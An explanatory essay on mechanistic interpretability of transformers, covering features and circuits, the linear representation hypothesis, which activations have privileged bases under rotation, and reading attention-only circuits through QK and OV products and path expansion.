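# Circuits and Features: Two Ways of Reading a Trained Transformer

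## Weights, activations, features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that examines the numbers inside a trained neural network to try to explain how it produces its outputs. Much of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. A transformer contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are the entries of its matrices. Training sets them, and they then stay the same whatever text the model receives. The activations are the vectors the model computes while processing a particular text, so they change with each new text.

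We can ask what a set of weights in a trained model computes and what a given activation represents. The answer to the first question is usually a circuit, a small part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation. The answer to the second is a list of features, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in French". Researchers often pursue the two questions separately, but it is hard to answer either one fully without the other.

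### One token's path through the model

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A decoder-only transformer, such as GPT-3, predicts each token from the tokens before it. Suppose the latest token is "Barack".

The model first looks up the token in its embedding matrix, W_E, which has one column of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The column for "Barack" becomes the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is a vector with hundreds of coordinates in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Much of the vocabulary in this area comes from that paper.

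The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron). Every layer "reads" the stream, meaning that it multiplies the vector by a matrix, and "writes" to it by adding its own output. No layer replaces the vector outright. At the end, the stream is the original embedding plus the sum of everything the layers have added. (Transformers also rescale the stream before each reading, a step known as layer normalization. Elhage and colleagues mostly fold this into the neighbouring weights.)

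An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and these are the only parts of the model that move information from one position to another. A head computes a value vector v_j = W_V x_j for each position j, where x_j is the stream at that position. It then takes a weighted average r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j over position i and the earlier ones, and adds W_O r_i to the stream at position i. To get the proportions A_ij, the head computes a score x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j for each pair of positions, and the softmax function turns the scores for each i into positive numbers that sum to one. People often call the A_ij "attention weights", but they change with every input, so they are activations. The head's weights are the four matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O.

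The MLP layer processes each position separately. One matrix maps the stream to a wider vector, typically with four times as many coordinates. A non-linear function is then applied to each coordinate separately. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A second matrix maps the result back to the width of the stream.

The unembedding matrix, W_U, comes after the last block and has one row per token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the final stream vector is that token's logit, its raw score as the next token. Another softmax converts the logits into probabilities. After "Barack", the token "Obama" should score high.

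### Why each question needs the other

The final stream is a sum, so the logit of "Obama" splits into contributions, one of which comes from the embedding of "Barack" without passing through any layer. Elhage and colleagues call this the direct path. Its weights are the product W_U W_E, and it can only express how often one token follows another, as in their example of "Barack" followed by "Obama".

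In a made-up example where the residual stream has only two coordinates, suppose the embedding of "Barack" is (3, 1) and the unembedding row of "Obama" is (2, −1). The direct path then adds 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5 to the logit of "Obama". The 3 is a weight, an entry of W_E, and inspecting it alone doesn't show what it does. It contributes +6 to "Obama", but if the row for "banana" is (−1, 3), it contributes −3 to "banana". The 5 is easier to interpret because it connects two known tokens. It means that "Obama" becomes more likely after "Barack".

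The same problem arises with activations. The vector (3, 1) appears in the stream whenever the token is "Barack", so in that sense it represents "Barack". But we can't infer its effect from when it occurs; we need the rows of W_U to see that it raises "Obama" by 5 and leaves "banana" unchanged (−3 + 3 = 0). The direction (1, 2) has no effect on "Obama", since 2 − 2 = 0, however reliably it tracks some property of the text. In a full model, heads and MLP layers also read the stream, so one direction can have many effects, or none.

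Tokens are convenient endpoints because we already know what they are, whereas the neurons deep inside a network are unlabeled. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) compares a network's weights to the assembly instructions of a compiled program. Someone reverse-engineering such a program has to work out what each register holds and give it a variable name before the instructions make sense. Finding out what a neuron responds to is like naming one of those variables.

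### From image models to transformers

*Visualizing Weights* is part of the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill that began in 2020 and brought the paired terms "features" and "circuits" into their present use. In the introductory essay, *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they labelled speculative: that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, that weights join features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different models. They had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim.

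They mainly studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. One early layer contains curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each in its own orientation. Many of their inputs come from simpler curve detectors in earlier layers, and the connection between two such neurons is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. The positive weights lie along the shape of the curve when the two detectors have similar orientations, and the weights are negative when the orientations are opposed. Interpreting these 25 weights requires knowing what the two neurons detect.

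The dependence ran the other way too. Of the seven arguments Olah and colleagues gave that these neurons really detect curves, three rest on the circuit: how earlier weights build the detector, how later neurons use it, and whether a version with every weight set by hand behaves similarly. (It largely did.)

Some neurons were harder to interpret this way. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The essay points out that such neurons make weights hard to read, because a single connection between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 relationships. Another neuron detected cars, and apparently nothing else, by looking for windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spread the car feature across several neurons that mostly detected dogs, which Olah and colleagues named superposition.

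Transformers changed the problem partly because they have attention heads, which InceptionV1 lacks. An attention head moves information between positions by an amount that depends on the input. Any layer can also pass information to any later layer through the residual stream, so the model does not store the connection between two distant layers as a matrix. Researchers have to compute it by multiplying the earlier layer's output weights by the later layer's input weights, and Elhage and colleagues call the results virtual weights.

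The stream also carries information between many more neurons than it has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the MLP layers that have already written to the stream contain about 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions, and the MLP layers that have yet to read it contain about as many again. These neurons are the closest counterparts of the curve detectors, but in 2021 they were the part of the model that Elhage and colleagues understood least. They studied models with no MLP layers and at most two attention layers, which they acknowledged was a major weakness of the work.

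### The basic terms

A *direction* in activation space is a fixed combination of coordinates, such as "twice the first minus the second". One dot product measures how much of an activation lies along it.

A *basis* is the set of coordinate axes used to write down a vector. A basis is privileged if the architecture or training makes its axes differ from other directions. The non-linearity in an MLP layer creates a privileged basis because it acts on each coordinate separately. The architecture gives the residual stream no privileged basis, so one could rotate the stream and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour.

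A *neuron* is one coordinate of an activation whose basis the architecture privileges. In a transformer, this means a hidden unit of an MLP layer. Some writers call any coordinate a neuron, but *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses the word only for values taken immediately after the non-linearity. The narrower sense is more useful here.

*Polysemanticity* means that one neuron or coordinate responds to several unrelated features, such as cats and cars. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes it as a pervasive challenge in state-of-the-art models.

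In *superposition*, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite orthogonal. Because the directions overlap a little, each feature has a small spurious effect on others, called interference. Superposition is a leading explanation of polysemanticity. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* points out that a single neuron can demonstrate polysemanticity, but a conclusive case for superposition requires finding more features than neurons.

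A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents, usually assumed to be a direction in activation space. This is adequate as a working description, but it is a weak definition because it does not specify which properties count.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions of a feature. The first is any function of the input. This is too broad, because "cat" and "car" seem like features while "cat plus car" seems like a mixture of two, yet the definition counts all three as features. The second is a property that humans understand. But AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical property that nobody has described yet, and it would be odd not to call that a feature. The third is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Elhage and colleagues wrote the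 paper with this third definition in mind, but they conceded that it is slightly circular and warned against settling on any definition too early.

Researchers still haven't agreed on a definition of "feature". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a model. This describes the field's practice but doesn't settle the dispute.

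### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that features are directions. In Elhage and colleagues' version, each feature i has a direction W_i, and when several features are present with strengths f_1, f_2 and so on, the activation is the sum f_1W_1 + f_2W_2 + … . Only the way features combine in the activation is assumed to be linear. Whether a text is sarcastic can be a very complicated function of its words, but under the hypothesis the model represents the result as some amount of a particular direction.

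It is reasonable to expect this because layers read their inputs by matrix multiplication, so a later neuron can pick out a feature that lies along a direction in one step, but would need more steps for a feature stored in some other way. Plenty of evidence also supports it, though the results depend on which feature researchers look for. Lee and colleagues describe a small GPT trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, could tell black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers instead used probes to tell the stones of the player about to move from the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99% in the fourth layer. A researcher who had tried only the black and white labels might have concluded that the board was not linearly represented.

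This makes the hypothesis ambiguous. A single counterexample refutes the strong form, that all features are directions. The weak form, that some are, is hard to refute and gives us no way to predict whether the next feature, or the same feature in next year's model, will be a direction. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is well-defined only for a stated model, location in that model, definition of the feature and dataset. That seems right, and much of the literature does not meet this standard. Many of the papers they review assume the hypothesis to justify a method.

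*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the strong form as almost certainly false for transformers. The best-known exceptions are features that occupy several dimensions, which Engels, Michaud and colleagues reported in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle, and so do the months.

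Engels and colleagues give a definition that distinguishes a circle, which lies in a two-dimensional plane, from a pair of ordinary features. A multidimensional feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude would be an example of the first case, and a separate axis for every breed of dog an example of the second. The weekday circle fits neither case, because a point's position along one axis limits where it can be along the other, however one turns the axes. Real data satisfy such conditions only by degrees, so in practice Engels and colleagues measured how close each candidate came.

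They also tested whether models use the circle. Given prompts like "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29; on the equivalent task with months they got 125 and 143 out of 144. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average value. In the early layers this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation. GPT-2 has the circles too, yet it got 8 of 49 on weekdays, roughly what guessing would give. Whatever its circle is for, it isn't this. (Feucht and colleagues reported in 2026 another case in which a model represents a cyclic concept as a circle without computing with it.)

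How much this weakens the hypothesis depends on its wording. A plane is still a linear subspace, and Engels and colleagues accept calling their features linear in that sense. They reject the claim that every feature is one-dimensional.

It is also doubtful that the model uses the whole circle. Engels and colleagues found that phrases like "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday, and took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but with explicit clock times it never exceeded 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, whereas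 a push of the same size along a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation steadily around the circle in an early layer, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between.

Gupta and colleagues read this as seven separate states that happen to form a ring. They admit that weekdays may be a special case because there are only seven of them, and they have not yet run the same tests on a concept that varies continuously, such as colour.

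## Which activations have meaningful coordinates

If features are directions, some of them might lie along the coordinate axes, where a researcher could find them by looking at one number at a time. There is reason to expect this only if the activation has a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that if one can change the axes without changing what the model computes, the original axes are arbitrary, and there is no reason to expect a coordinate to differ from any other direction.

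We can determine whether each kind of activation in a transformer has meaningful coordinates by examining the input tokens, one block, and the output logits.

### Rotating the residual stream

An orthogonal matrix R rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Its transpose undoes it, so RᵀR is the identity. Suppose we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by R on the left. The embedding W_E becomes R W_E, and the output matrices of the heads and the MLP layer change in the same way. We also multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by Rᵀ on the right, so W_Q becomes W_Q Rᵀ, and likewise for W_K, W_V, the MLP's input matrix and the unembedding W_U.

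When this altered model runs, the stream starts at Rx instead of x. Each head computes the same query as before, W_Q RᵀR x = W_Q x, and its keys and values don't change either. So the attention pattern A_ij is the same, and the head's output is R times the old output. Adding it to the stream gives R times the old sum. The MLP layer's output is also R times the old one, and the same holds for every later block. At the end the unembedding computes W_U RᵀR x = W_U x, so the logits don't change.

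In the made-up model from the previous section, the embedding of "Barack" was (3, 1) and the unembedding row of "Obama" was (2, −1). Let R be the rotation by about 53 degrees that sends (a, b) to (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b). R changes the embedding to (1, 3) and the row to (2, 1), and the logit is still 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5.

We can now add an MLP neuron that has input weights (1, 2) and output weights (0.4, −0.2) in the original model. Its value there is 3 + 2 = 5, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so it adds (2, −1) to the stream, making it (5, 0). In the rotated model, the neuron has input weights (−1, 2) and output weights (0.4, 0.2). Its value is again 5, from −1 + 6, so it adds (2, 1) to the stream, making it (3, 4). Both models give "Obama" a logit of 10.

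After "Barack", the second coordinate is zero in the first model, but neither coordinate is zero in the second. The two models produce the same output for every text, so the zero only reflects how we happened to write the model down. The neuron's value, however, is 5 in both models.

### Why the same trick fails inside the MLP

Rotating the MLP's hidden vector just before ReLU and undoing the rotation just after can change the next layer's input. For example, ReLU normally turns the hidden vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1), so the next layer receives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

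*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown et al., 2022) works out which changes of coordinates are allowed. A matrix A is allowed before a non-linearity σ if some matrix B has the same effect when applied afterwards, so that σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x. For ReLU, the allowed matrices are those that reorder the neurons and multiply each one by a positive number. If A mixed two coordinates, ReLU(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂) would bend along a slanted line, whereas any weighted sum of ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) can bend only where x₁ or x₂ is zero. Negative multiples fail because changing an input's sign changes whether ReLU keeps it or sets it to zero.

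Positive multiples work because doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights doesn't affect the model. So ReLU fixes the axes but not the scale along them, and an activation of 10 in one neuron isn't necessarily "stronger" than an activation of 2 in another. Smoother functions allow fewer changes. GELU, a smooth version of ReLU, goes from 0.84 to 1.95 when its input doubles from 1 to 2, but from −0.16 to −0.05 when its input doubles from −1 to −2. No single factor undoes both changes, so the neurons can only be reordered. The same is true of the sigmoid function.

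Godfrey and colleagues also tested this on a five-layer image classifier. They multiplied the weights of one layer by either an allowed matrix or a random rotation, froze the network up to that layer, and trained the rest for another 50 epochs. The later layers recovered much more of the lost accuracy after an allowed change than after a rotation. The network was small and had no attention heads, but the argument about ReLU is the same in a transformer.

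### Inside an attention head

Like the stream, values have no meaningful coordinates. Averaging them over positions and multiplying by W_O are both linear operations, so we can replace W_V with M W_V and W_O with W_O M⁻¹ for any invertible M without changing the head's output. Values allow more changes of basis than the stream does, because M doesn't have to preserve lengths and each head can have its own M.

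Queries and keys affect the model only through their dot products. If we multiply the queries by an invertible matrix Λ and the keys by the transpose of its inverse, every dot product stays the same. For example, suppose a query is (2, 3) and two keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the scores are 2 and 3. One such change turns the query into (2, 1) and the keys into (1, 0) and (1, 1). The scores are still 2 and 3, but the keys, which were perpendicular, now have a cosine similarity of about 0.71.

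So the function a model computes does not determine even the angle between two keys. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. They don't dispute that KeyDiff performs well, but they object to using cosines, norms and principal components of keys to explain why, since one could rewrite the weights so that the model computes the same function while KeyDiff discards different tokens.

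The attention pattern has no such freedom, because mixing two of its entries would mix two places in the text. Only the numbering of the heads is arbitrary, because the model just adds up their outputs. Tokens and logits also have fixed coordinates, one for each entry in the vocabulary. (Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but this shifts the vector and leaves its axes where they were.)

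Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, recall an earlier theorem about plain attention layers. Outside a negligible set of weights, any two such layers that compute the same function differ only in the order of their heads and in two invertible maps per head, one for queries and keys and one for values.

### Normalization, rotary positions and gates

Real models contain a few operations that the plain block leaves out, and these reduce the freedom.

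Most current models normalize the stream before each layer reads it. RMSNorm, the simpler of the two common methods, divides the vector by its length (up to a constant) and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, the gain. Although each gain belongs to one coordinate, the gains do not single out the axes, because a matrix multiplication always comes next and one can fold the gains into that matrix in advance. The remaining operation, division by length, does not depend on the choice of axes.

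Without normalization, we could apply any invertible matrix to the stream and compensate in the weights, leaving the model's output unchanged. Normalization divides by the vector's length, so stretching one coordinate causes errors. For example, doubling the first coordinate turns (3, 4) into (6, 4), whose length is 7.2 instead of 5. If we normalize and then undo the stretch, we get 0.69 times the right answer. For (0, 5), which the stretch leaves alone, we get the right answer. The error depends on the vector, so no fixed matrix can correct it. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that orthogonal matrices work, because they preserve lengths. Multiplying everything written to the stream by a single positive number also works, because the normalization divides it out.

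*DOTResize* (2025) describes a way to use a general invertible matrix. The method splits the matrix into an orthogonal factor and a triangular one, applies the orthogonal factor before RMSNorm, and moves the triangular one into the weights that follow, so the stream itself is still only rotated.

LayerNorm, the older method, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. This removes the part of the vector along (1, 1, …, 1), which makes that direction special, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. In the two-coordinate example, subtracting the average turns (5, 0) into (2.5, −2.5) but (3, 4) into (−0.5, 0.5), which is much shorter, so the rotated model would no longer match the original. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) avoids this by allowing only rotations that leave the all-ones vector unchanged. Ashkboos and colleagues instead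 build the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, so the model needs only RMSNorm and every rotation is allowed again. In either case, the special direction has equal components along all the axes, so it gives no individual coordinate a meaning.

Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) divide the coordinates of each head's queries and keys into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The first pair turns by one radian per token, and the last turns extremely slowly. As a result, the dot product of a query and a key depends on the distance between their tokens. A change of basis that mixed a fast pair with a slow one, or stretched a pair in only one direction, would break this relationship. Tran and colleagues prove that the only changes of basis still allowed for queries and keys are one rotation and one rescaling per pair.

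Each pair therefore spans a plane fixed by the architecture, but the two axes within that plane are still arbitrary. We can meaningfully measure how much a plane contributes to an attention score, but not how much a single coordinate does. As Yao and colleagues note, cosines between keys also remain arbitrary, because each plane can have its own scale.

Many models also save memory through grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Heads in the same group must then change basis together. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts G × D free parameters for queries and keys when a model has both features, where G is the number of groups and D is the head size, compared with H × D² for H ordinary heads. With 32 heads of size 128 in 8 groups, there are 1,024 free parameters instead of 524,288.

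Finally, many MLP layers are gated. They compute two hidden vectors from the stream, apply a non-linearity to one of them, and multiply the two coordinate by coordinate. This multiplication would fix the axes even without the non-linearity. The product of (1, 1) and (1, −1) is (1, −1), but if we rotate both by 45 degrees, they become (0, √2) and (√2, 0), and their product is zero. Gating does allow some extra rescaling. We can multiply a coordinate of the ungated vector by any non-zero number and divide the matching output weights by the same number without changing the layer's output. Since that number can be negative, even the sign of a neuron in a gated layer is arbitrary.

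The table puts these results next to the classification that Elhage and colleagues gave in 2021.

| Activation | Allowed changes in a plain block | Allowed changes with normalization, RoPE or gating | 2021 classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | None | None | Privileged |
| Residual stream, and the outputs added to it | Any invertible map | Rotations and reflections, plus one overall rescaling; with unconverted LayerNorm, only those that keep the all-ones direction | Not privileged |
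| Queries and keys | Any invertible map of the queries, with the inverse transpose for the keys | With RoPE, one rotation and one rescaling in each plane | Not privileged |
| Attention pattern | None | None | Privileged |
| Values, and their weighted averages | Any invertible map | The same, but with one shared map per group in grouped-query attention | Not privileged |
| MLP hidden layer | Reordering, plus positive rescaling for ReLU | With gating, reordering plus rescaling by any non-zero number | Privileged |
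| Logits | None | None | Privileged |

The old classification is still mostly correct, but it has only two categories, privileged and not privileged, and queries and keys under RoPE fall somewhere between them. Calling queries and keys "not privileged" was correct for the models in the 2021 paper, because those models added position information just before W_Q and W_K.

### Rotating real models

A rotation that is harmless in exact arithmetic could still do damage in practice, because computers round their numbers. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this on a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. They trained it with a version of RMSNorm that has one gain for the whole vector, which worked as well as LayerNorm, and then multiplied the trained weights by a random rotation and its transpose.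 The test loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, rose slightly on average, by far less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

People who compress models now depend on this result. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the stream of a trained model so that its axes line up with its principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and then delete the least important ones. The rotation alone doesn't change the predictions, so any damage comes from the deletion. The damage is fairly mild. Removing 25% of the coordinates of LLAMA-2 70B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, from 3.32 to 4.60 on a standard text. When they had earlier tried deleting the columns with the smallest norms without rotating, perplexity rose into the thousands after only a few columns. The comparison isn't quite fair to the original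 axes, since the principal components were computed from sample data, but the result is what one would expect if information in the stream is spread over many coordinates.

Other methods start from the same step. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates language models before storing their numbers in 4 bits, and *TopK-Guided* (2026), which speeds up models by skipping small activations, runs all of its experiments on rotated weights. Rotating the MLP's hidden layer, however, takes extra computation each time the model runs. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that one can rotate the hidden vector after the non-linearity and undo this in the output matrix, but that the weights cannot fully absorb the rotation.

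### What this means for studying activations

For tokens, logits, attention patterns and MLP neurons, it makes sense to pick one coordinate and ask what it does. For the residual stream and for queries, keys and values, a researcher needs another way to find meaningful directions. They might subtract the embedding of "man" from that of "woman" to get a gender direction, train a probe, or fit a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions. They can also multiply weight matrices together across the arbitrary coordinates until the product's inputs and outputs are tokens or neurons, as in the QK and OV products.

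The arguments above also limit what one can measure. Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by which changes of basis leave them unchanged. Any invertible map preserves the number of dimensions that a set of activations spans, so this number is safe to report for values. Rotations and uniform rescaling preserve cosines but stretching does not, so cosines are reasonable to use in the stream of a model with RMSNorm but unreliable among values or keys. Rotations also preserve lengths, but any rescaling changes them.

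The stream and the value vectors are also hard to study because they are what Elhage and colleagues call bottleneck activations, which have fewer dimensions than the activations on either side. A value vector often has only 64 or 128 coordinates, and its head can carry information from one position's stream to another's only through that vector. Elhage and colleagues expected bottlenecks to be unusually difficult to interpret, which is a major reason they worked with virtual weights instead of analyzing the stream directly. Being a bottleneck is separate from lacking privileged axes. Putting a ReLU on a narrow vector would give it meaningful axes, but it would still be a bottleneck.

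One could object that all of this is beside the point. Training produces one particular set of weights, and the geometry of those weights is a fact about the model we actually have, whatever other weights would have done the same job. Yao and colleagues accept this. They reply that such a fact concerns the weights together with the training procedure that produced them, so anyone who wants to generalize from it should check that it recurs across random seeds and training runs. I think this is the right way to understand the rotation argument: it shows that the architecture gives the stream's axes no special role, but it can't show that training never will. (A few stream coordinates do stand out in practice, apparently because of how the models were trained.)

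Privileged axes make it possible for features to line up with neurons, and some evidence suggests they encourage it, but they don't guarantee it. Godfrey and colleagues counted the units in a ResNet-50 image model that respond to a recognizable visual concept, then rotated the axes and counted again. Rotation reduced the number of such units in the ordinary network, which applies ReLU at the point where they were counted. It did not reduce the number in a modified ResNet-50 or in another network, ConvNeXt, neither of which has a non-linearity there.

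But this only encourages features to align with neurons, and many neurons respond to several unrelated features. The same researchers joined the early layers of one image classifier to the late layers of another, trained from a different random start. If both networks had learned the same neurons in a different order and at different scales, a connecting layer that could only reorder and rescale them would have been enough. At most layers, this restricted connection reduced accuracy by less than about 10%, which is surprisingly little. An unrestricted linear layer did better, though, so the two networks' neurons differed in more than order and scale.

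## Reading circuits from the weights of attention-only models

Rotating the residual stream changes its coordinates but not what the model computes, so a single coordinate tells us little. Products of weight matrices can still be readable if the stream's coordinates cancel out. Elhage and colleagues based their 2021 method on this fact. They studied small models without MLP layers. A typical layer had 12 heads of size 64, giving the stream 768 coordinates, and the vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens.

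The zero-layer model consists only of the direct path. Its logits are W_U W_E t, where t is a vector with a 1 in the current token's place and 0 everywhere else.

### Splitting a head in two

An attention head adds W_O r_i to the stream at position i, where r_i = Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j. Since W_O is the same for every position, we can move it inside the sum:

output at i = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

The attention scores are x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j. The head's four matrices act only as two products, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K and W_OV = W_O W_V. The QK circuit determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from them.

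Multiplying a head's query matrix with its key matrix, and its value matrix with its output matrix, removes the arbitrary coordinates of queries, keys and values. The products are much larger than the original matrices, so they would be an inefficient way to run the model. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026), which proposes an attention layer designed to be easier to interpret, describes the OV circuit as the opaque half of a head. Value vectors are harder to read than attention patterns, which can simply be plotted. Even after the multiplication, the circuits are expressed in the residual stream's coordinates, which are just as arbitrary.

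### From tokens to tokens

The remedy is to keep multiplying until both ends of the product are tokens. In a one-layer model, the final stream at position i is the token's embedding plus the outputs of the heads. Applying W_U to each part separately gives

logits at i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j

Elhage and colleagues call this the path expansion. A model with 12 heads has 13 paths from tokens to logits: the direct path and one through each head. The attention scores expand in the same way, into t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E) t_j.

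The expanded matrices have one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary, so the stream's coordinates no longer appear in them. Any rotation of the stream cancels out, as it did for the direct path.

We can check this in the made-up model with two coordinates, where the unembedding row of "Obama" is (2, −1). Suppose "Obama" has the embedding (1, 2) and appears earlier in the text, and a head of size one has value weights (0, 1) and output weights (2, 1). The value at "Obama" is 2. The output weights raise the logit of "Obama" by 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3 for each unit of value, so the entry of the expanded OV matrix from "Obama" to "Obama" is 6. If the head gives that position an attention weight of one half, the logit rises by 3. After the 53-degree rotation from the previous section, the embedding is (−1, 2), the value weights are (−0.8, 0.6), the output weights are (0.4, 2.2) and the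 unembedding row is (2, 1). All four vectors have changed, but the value is still 2, the effect per unit is still 3, and the entry is still 6.

The formula for the logits isn't linear as a whole, because the attention proportions also depend on the tokens. To handle this, Elhage and colleagues freeze the attention patterns. They imagine running the model once on a text and recording every pattern, then running it again with the recorded patterns. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the tokens, and the direct path and the OV circuits describe that function completely. The QK circuits alone determine the recorded patterns, so we can study the OV and QK circuits separately.

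How much attention a token gets also depends on the scores of the other tokens in the text. Suppose the QK matrix gives a pair of tokens a score of 2, and every other possible source token scores 0. With seven other tokens, 51% of the head's attention goes to the source token in the pair. With 99 others, only 7% does. A token with a very high score and no OV effect would take up nearly all the attention, leaving the head with almost no effect wherever that token appeared. So the two matrices show a head's tendencies, but they are not a list of independent rules that reproduces the model.

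### Skip-trigrams and their bugs

A head's QK matrix shows which later tokens attend to a given source token, and its OV matrix shows which next tokens that source token makes more likely. Elhage and colleagues call the resulting pattern of three tokens (source, current and next) a skip-trigram. For example, if "Israel" appears earlier in a text and the current token is "K", one head raises the logit of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset".

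"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" examines the largest entries in the expanded matrices and finds that most heads in one-layer models devote much of their capacity to copying. A token that receives attention raises its own logit and, to a lesser degree, those of similar tokens. The QK circuit mostly makes positions attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next. Some of this copying compensates for the way the tokenizer splits words. For example, "Ralph" is one token when it follows a space, but otherwise it splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph".

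One can also predict a particular kind of mistake from the matrices. A single head's effect is a product of two factors, f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) f₂(a, c), where a is the source token, b the current one and c the next one. Suppose a head helps to predict both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". If "in" and "at" each attend to "keep" with weight 0.5, and "keep" adds 4 to the logits of "mind" and "bay", then all four combinations rise by 2, including "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The direct path can offset this by making "bay" less likely after "in" whatever the source token is, but no choice of weights within the head can raise the two correct combinations without also raising the two wrong ones.

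Elhage and colleagues frequently found such bugs. They did not measure how much the bugs hurt the model's performance, but by reading the weights they explained a mistake that would be baffling from its outputs alone.

### Testing whether a head copies

Searching for large entries in an expanded OV matrix only gives examples, so Elhage and colleagues used the matrix's eigenvalues to summarize it. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. In an OV matrix, a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination, which is roughly copying. A random matrix should have as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so an excess of positive ones suggests copying. (One can compute the non-zero eigenvalues from a 64 × 64 matrix, because the products AB and BA have the same non-zero eigenvalues.)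 By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to a significant extent.

The eigenvalue test for copying can be wrong about individual tokens. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens. The first lowers its own logit by 1 and raises the second's by 4, while the second lowers the first's by 3 and raises its own by 6. The eigenvalues are 2 and 3, both positive, yet the first token suppresses itself. The eigenvalues always sum to the tokens' total effect on their own logits, here −1 + 6 = 5, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average.

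Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this. They also looked directly at how tokens affect their own logits and at how often a token raises its own logit more than any other, and these measures supported the same conclusion. It is harder to decide what should count as copying. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copy gender, number or tense from nearby words without copying any particular word.

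### How heads in different layers combine

A head in the second layer reads a stream to which the first layer has already added its output. Let e_i be the embedding at position i and w_i the output of one first-layer head there. Leaving out the other heads, the second-layer head's attention score is

(e_i + w_i)ᵀ W_QK (e_j + w_j) = e_iᵀ W_QK e_j + e_iᵀ W_QK w_j + w_iᵀ W_QK e_j + w_iᵀ W_QK w_j

In the term e_iᵀ W_QK w_j, the earlier head affects the later head's keys, which is called K-composition. In w_iᵀ W_QK e_j, it affects the queries, which is called Q-composition. In the last term, it affects both. The earlier head can also affect the later head's values, which is called V-composition.

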